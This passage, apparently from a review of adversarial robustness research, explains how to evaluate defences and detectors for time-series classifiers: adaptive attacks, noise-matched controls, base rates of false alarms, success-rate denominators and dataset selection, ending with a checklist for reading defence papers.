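In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, the case closest to time series is a detector for attacks on speech recognition. It transcribes part of a recording and checks whether the result agrees with the start of the full transcript. Its designers had tried a joint attack that didn't always succeed, even with no limit on the distortion. That was suspicious, since an attacker with no limit could simply replace the recording. Tramèr and colleagues made the full recording and three shorter versions all produce the target phrase or its beginning. This attack always fooled both the recogniser and the detector. The median of the largest change needed rose from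 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

An adaptive attack should also do clearly better than one that ignores the defence. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that blends each image with others before classifying it. Accuracy was 63.4% against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. An attack that computed gradients through the blending reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

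Some systems also show an explanation, usually a map of the time steps that influenced the label most. A test still has to check the label itself, even though users may see a stable explanation as a sign of a reliable decision. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* found that an attacker can force a wrong label while keeping the explanation close to a plausible one for the original class.

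### Controls for claims about statistics

A strong attack can show whether a defence holds, but controls are needed to show whether a particular statistic explains the result. The simplest control is random noise with the same power as the attack, where power is the average of δₜ² and δₜ is the change at time t. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 has a power of 0.01. Moving each point up or down by 0.1 at random matches both its power and its largest change. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 matches only the power, because about a third of its values exceed the budget.

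Noise used as a control has to match the attack's perturbation. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the trend-preserving attack changed only 5 of 128 points. If each moved by 0.1, the perturbation's mean power is about 0.0004, so noise spread over the whole series would need a standard deviation of only 0.02. A second control could add noise of size 0.1 to the same five points.

Kim and colleagues ran a related control for position. They kept the same share of BIM's changes as their own attack used, but chose the positions at random. This fooled the network less often on every dataset, so the positions their attack chose did matter.

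A detector can also be tested on series with added noise. If it flags 10% of clean series, 90% of attacked series and 85% of series with noise as large as the attack's perturbation, it is mostly detecting roughness.

If the claim is that a shift in the mean and variance causes the errors, the test also needs the two altered series described earlier. The table gives the expected result for each.

| Series | If the shift causes the error | If the shift is only a trace |
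|---|---|---|
| Attacked, original mean and variance restored | The correct label returns | The wrong label stays, but an alarm may stop |
| Clean, attacked mean and variance imposed | The wrong label appears | The correct label stays, but an alarm may sound |

Real results will fall in between. Suppose restoration corrects 30 of 100 wrong labels, but a random change of the same size corrects 25. Then only about five of the corrections are evidence that the statistics caused the errors. If the system normalises every series, it undoes the shift in the second row, so that shift alone can't cause errors.

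No similar formula restores sample entropy to its original value, but researchers could apply the noise-matching test described earlier for local statistics, checking the defence's alarms as well as the classifier's labels.

### Count the right errors

A detector's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks, wrongly flags 10% of clean series, and one series in 1,000 is attacked. Out of 100,000 series:

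| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 alarms are correct, or 0.9%. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A small test can't confirm a rate that low, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 clean series could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1%.

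A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, so it shows how many more false alarms come with each improvement in detection. When Carlini and Wagner tried two detectors on small photographs, catching 70% of attacks meant wrongly flagging 40% of clean images. If a detector will face an informed attacker, researchers should redraw the curve using attacks designed to evade that detector.

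Accuracy does not show this trade-off, and it depends on the share of attacked series in the test set. If two-thirds of the series are attacked, a detector that always answers "attacked" has an accuracy of 67%. A detector that catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 60% of clean series has an accuracy of 77%. Balanced accuracy, which gives attacked and clean series equal weight, is 50% for the first detector and 67.5% for the second.

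An attack's success rate also needs a clear denominator. Suppose 90 of 100 attacked series fool the classifier, and a detector stops 80% of the series, independently of whether they fool the classifier. Of the 20 that get through, 18 fool the classifier. The attack's success rate is 18% of all attacked series, but 90% of those that pass the detector. A detector that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce the first figure to 0.9% and leave the second at 90%, so only the first measures the protection. The wording and the formula in Kim and colleagues' paper use different denominators.

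The classifier's and the detector's errors may not be independent. If the 20 series that pass the detector include all ten that never fooled the classifier, only ten attacks succeed. Researchers therefore have to count the attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, instead of multiplying two published rates.

### Datasets, averages and repeated runs

Choosing datasets after seeing the results can make a useless detector look slightly useful. If a detector guesses at random on many datasets, each with 28 clean and 28 attacked series, its accuracy will average about 56% on the datasets where it happens to beat 50%. Kim and colleagues selected their 55 datasets this way, although their detectors did far too well on many of them for luck to explain.

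Datasets can also overlap. The 55 include the Freezer, InsectEPG and MixedShapes data twice each, once with a regular training set and once with a small one. A significance test that treats all 55 as independent will somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. The three datasets in *GENADA* are too few to support strong conclusions about time series in general.

An average can hide very different results. Against the protected fully connected network, the trend-preserving attack's success rates ranged from 0.4% to 100%, with an average of 41%. The average also depends on how it is calculated. If an attack succeeds on 14 of Coffee's 28 test series and on 100 of 1,000 series in another dataset, the average of the two rates is 30%, but the rate over all the series is 11%. The first figure counts each dataset equally, as one example of a task, while the second mostly reflects the larger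 dataset. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports the results for each dataset.

Results for each dataset also let readers find mistakes. Kim and colleagues list a 0.4% success rate for FaceFour, but that dataset has 88 test series, so one success would be 1.1%. Some results for that network are probably listed under the wrong dataset, which wouldn't change the average.

Small test sets make measured success rates uncertain. On the 28 test series in Coffee, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a difference of 5 points between two defences could easily be due to chance.

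Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar generated their PGD and momentum attacks five times for each dataset and averaged the detector's results. This accounts for variation in the attack, but retraining could also produce a different classifier. A fuller test would repeat the experiment with newly trained classifiers and detectors and report the spread of the results.

The average success rate per attempt can understate the risk when an attacker can try several times. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works. When the defence is random, a single error may occur by chance and may not be enough for the attacker. Athalye and colleagues therefore also used a stricter rule for some random defences, counting an attack as successful only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten.

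### A checklist for reading a defence paper

Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence can pass every item on a checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't. These questions are most useful for finding gaps in the evidence:

- **Attacker:** Does the paper state what the attacker knows, and does at least one test give the attacker full knowledge of the defence?
- **Budget:** Is it in standard deviations, and does the attacker act before or after normalisation?
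- **Clean data:** What are the accuracy and the false-alarm rate without an attack?
- **Strength:** Did the researchers try more steps, several starting points and different kinds of attack?
- **Gradients:** Does a weaker attack ever beat a stronger one?
- **Adaptation:** Did an attack target the classifier and the defence together, and did it beat the standard attacks?
- **Statistics:** Is there a control with noise of equal power? If the paper claims that a statistic causes the errors, did the researchers restore it in attacked series and shift it in clean ones?
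- **Scoring:** Is the success rate a share of all attacked series that were initially correct, or only of those that passed the detector?
- **Data:** Did the researchers choose the datasets in advance, and do they report each dataset's result and the variation between runs?
- **Code:** Can other researchers download the trained models and attack them?
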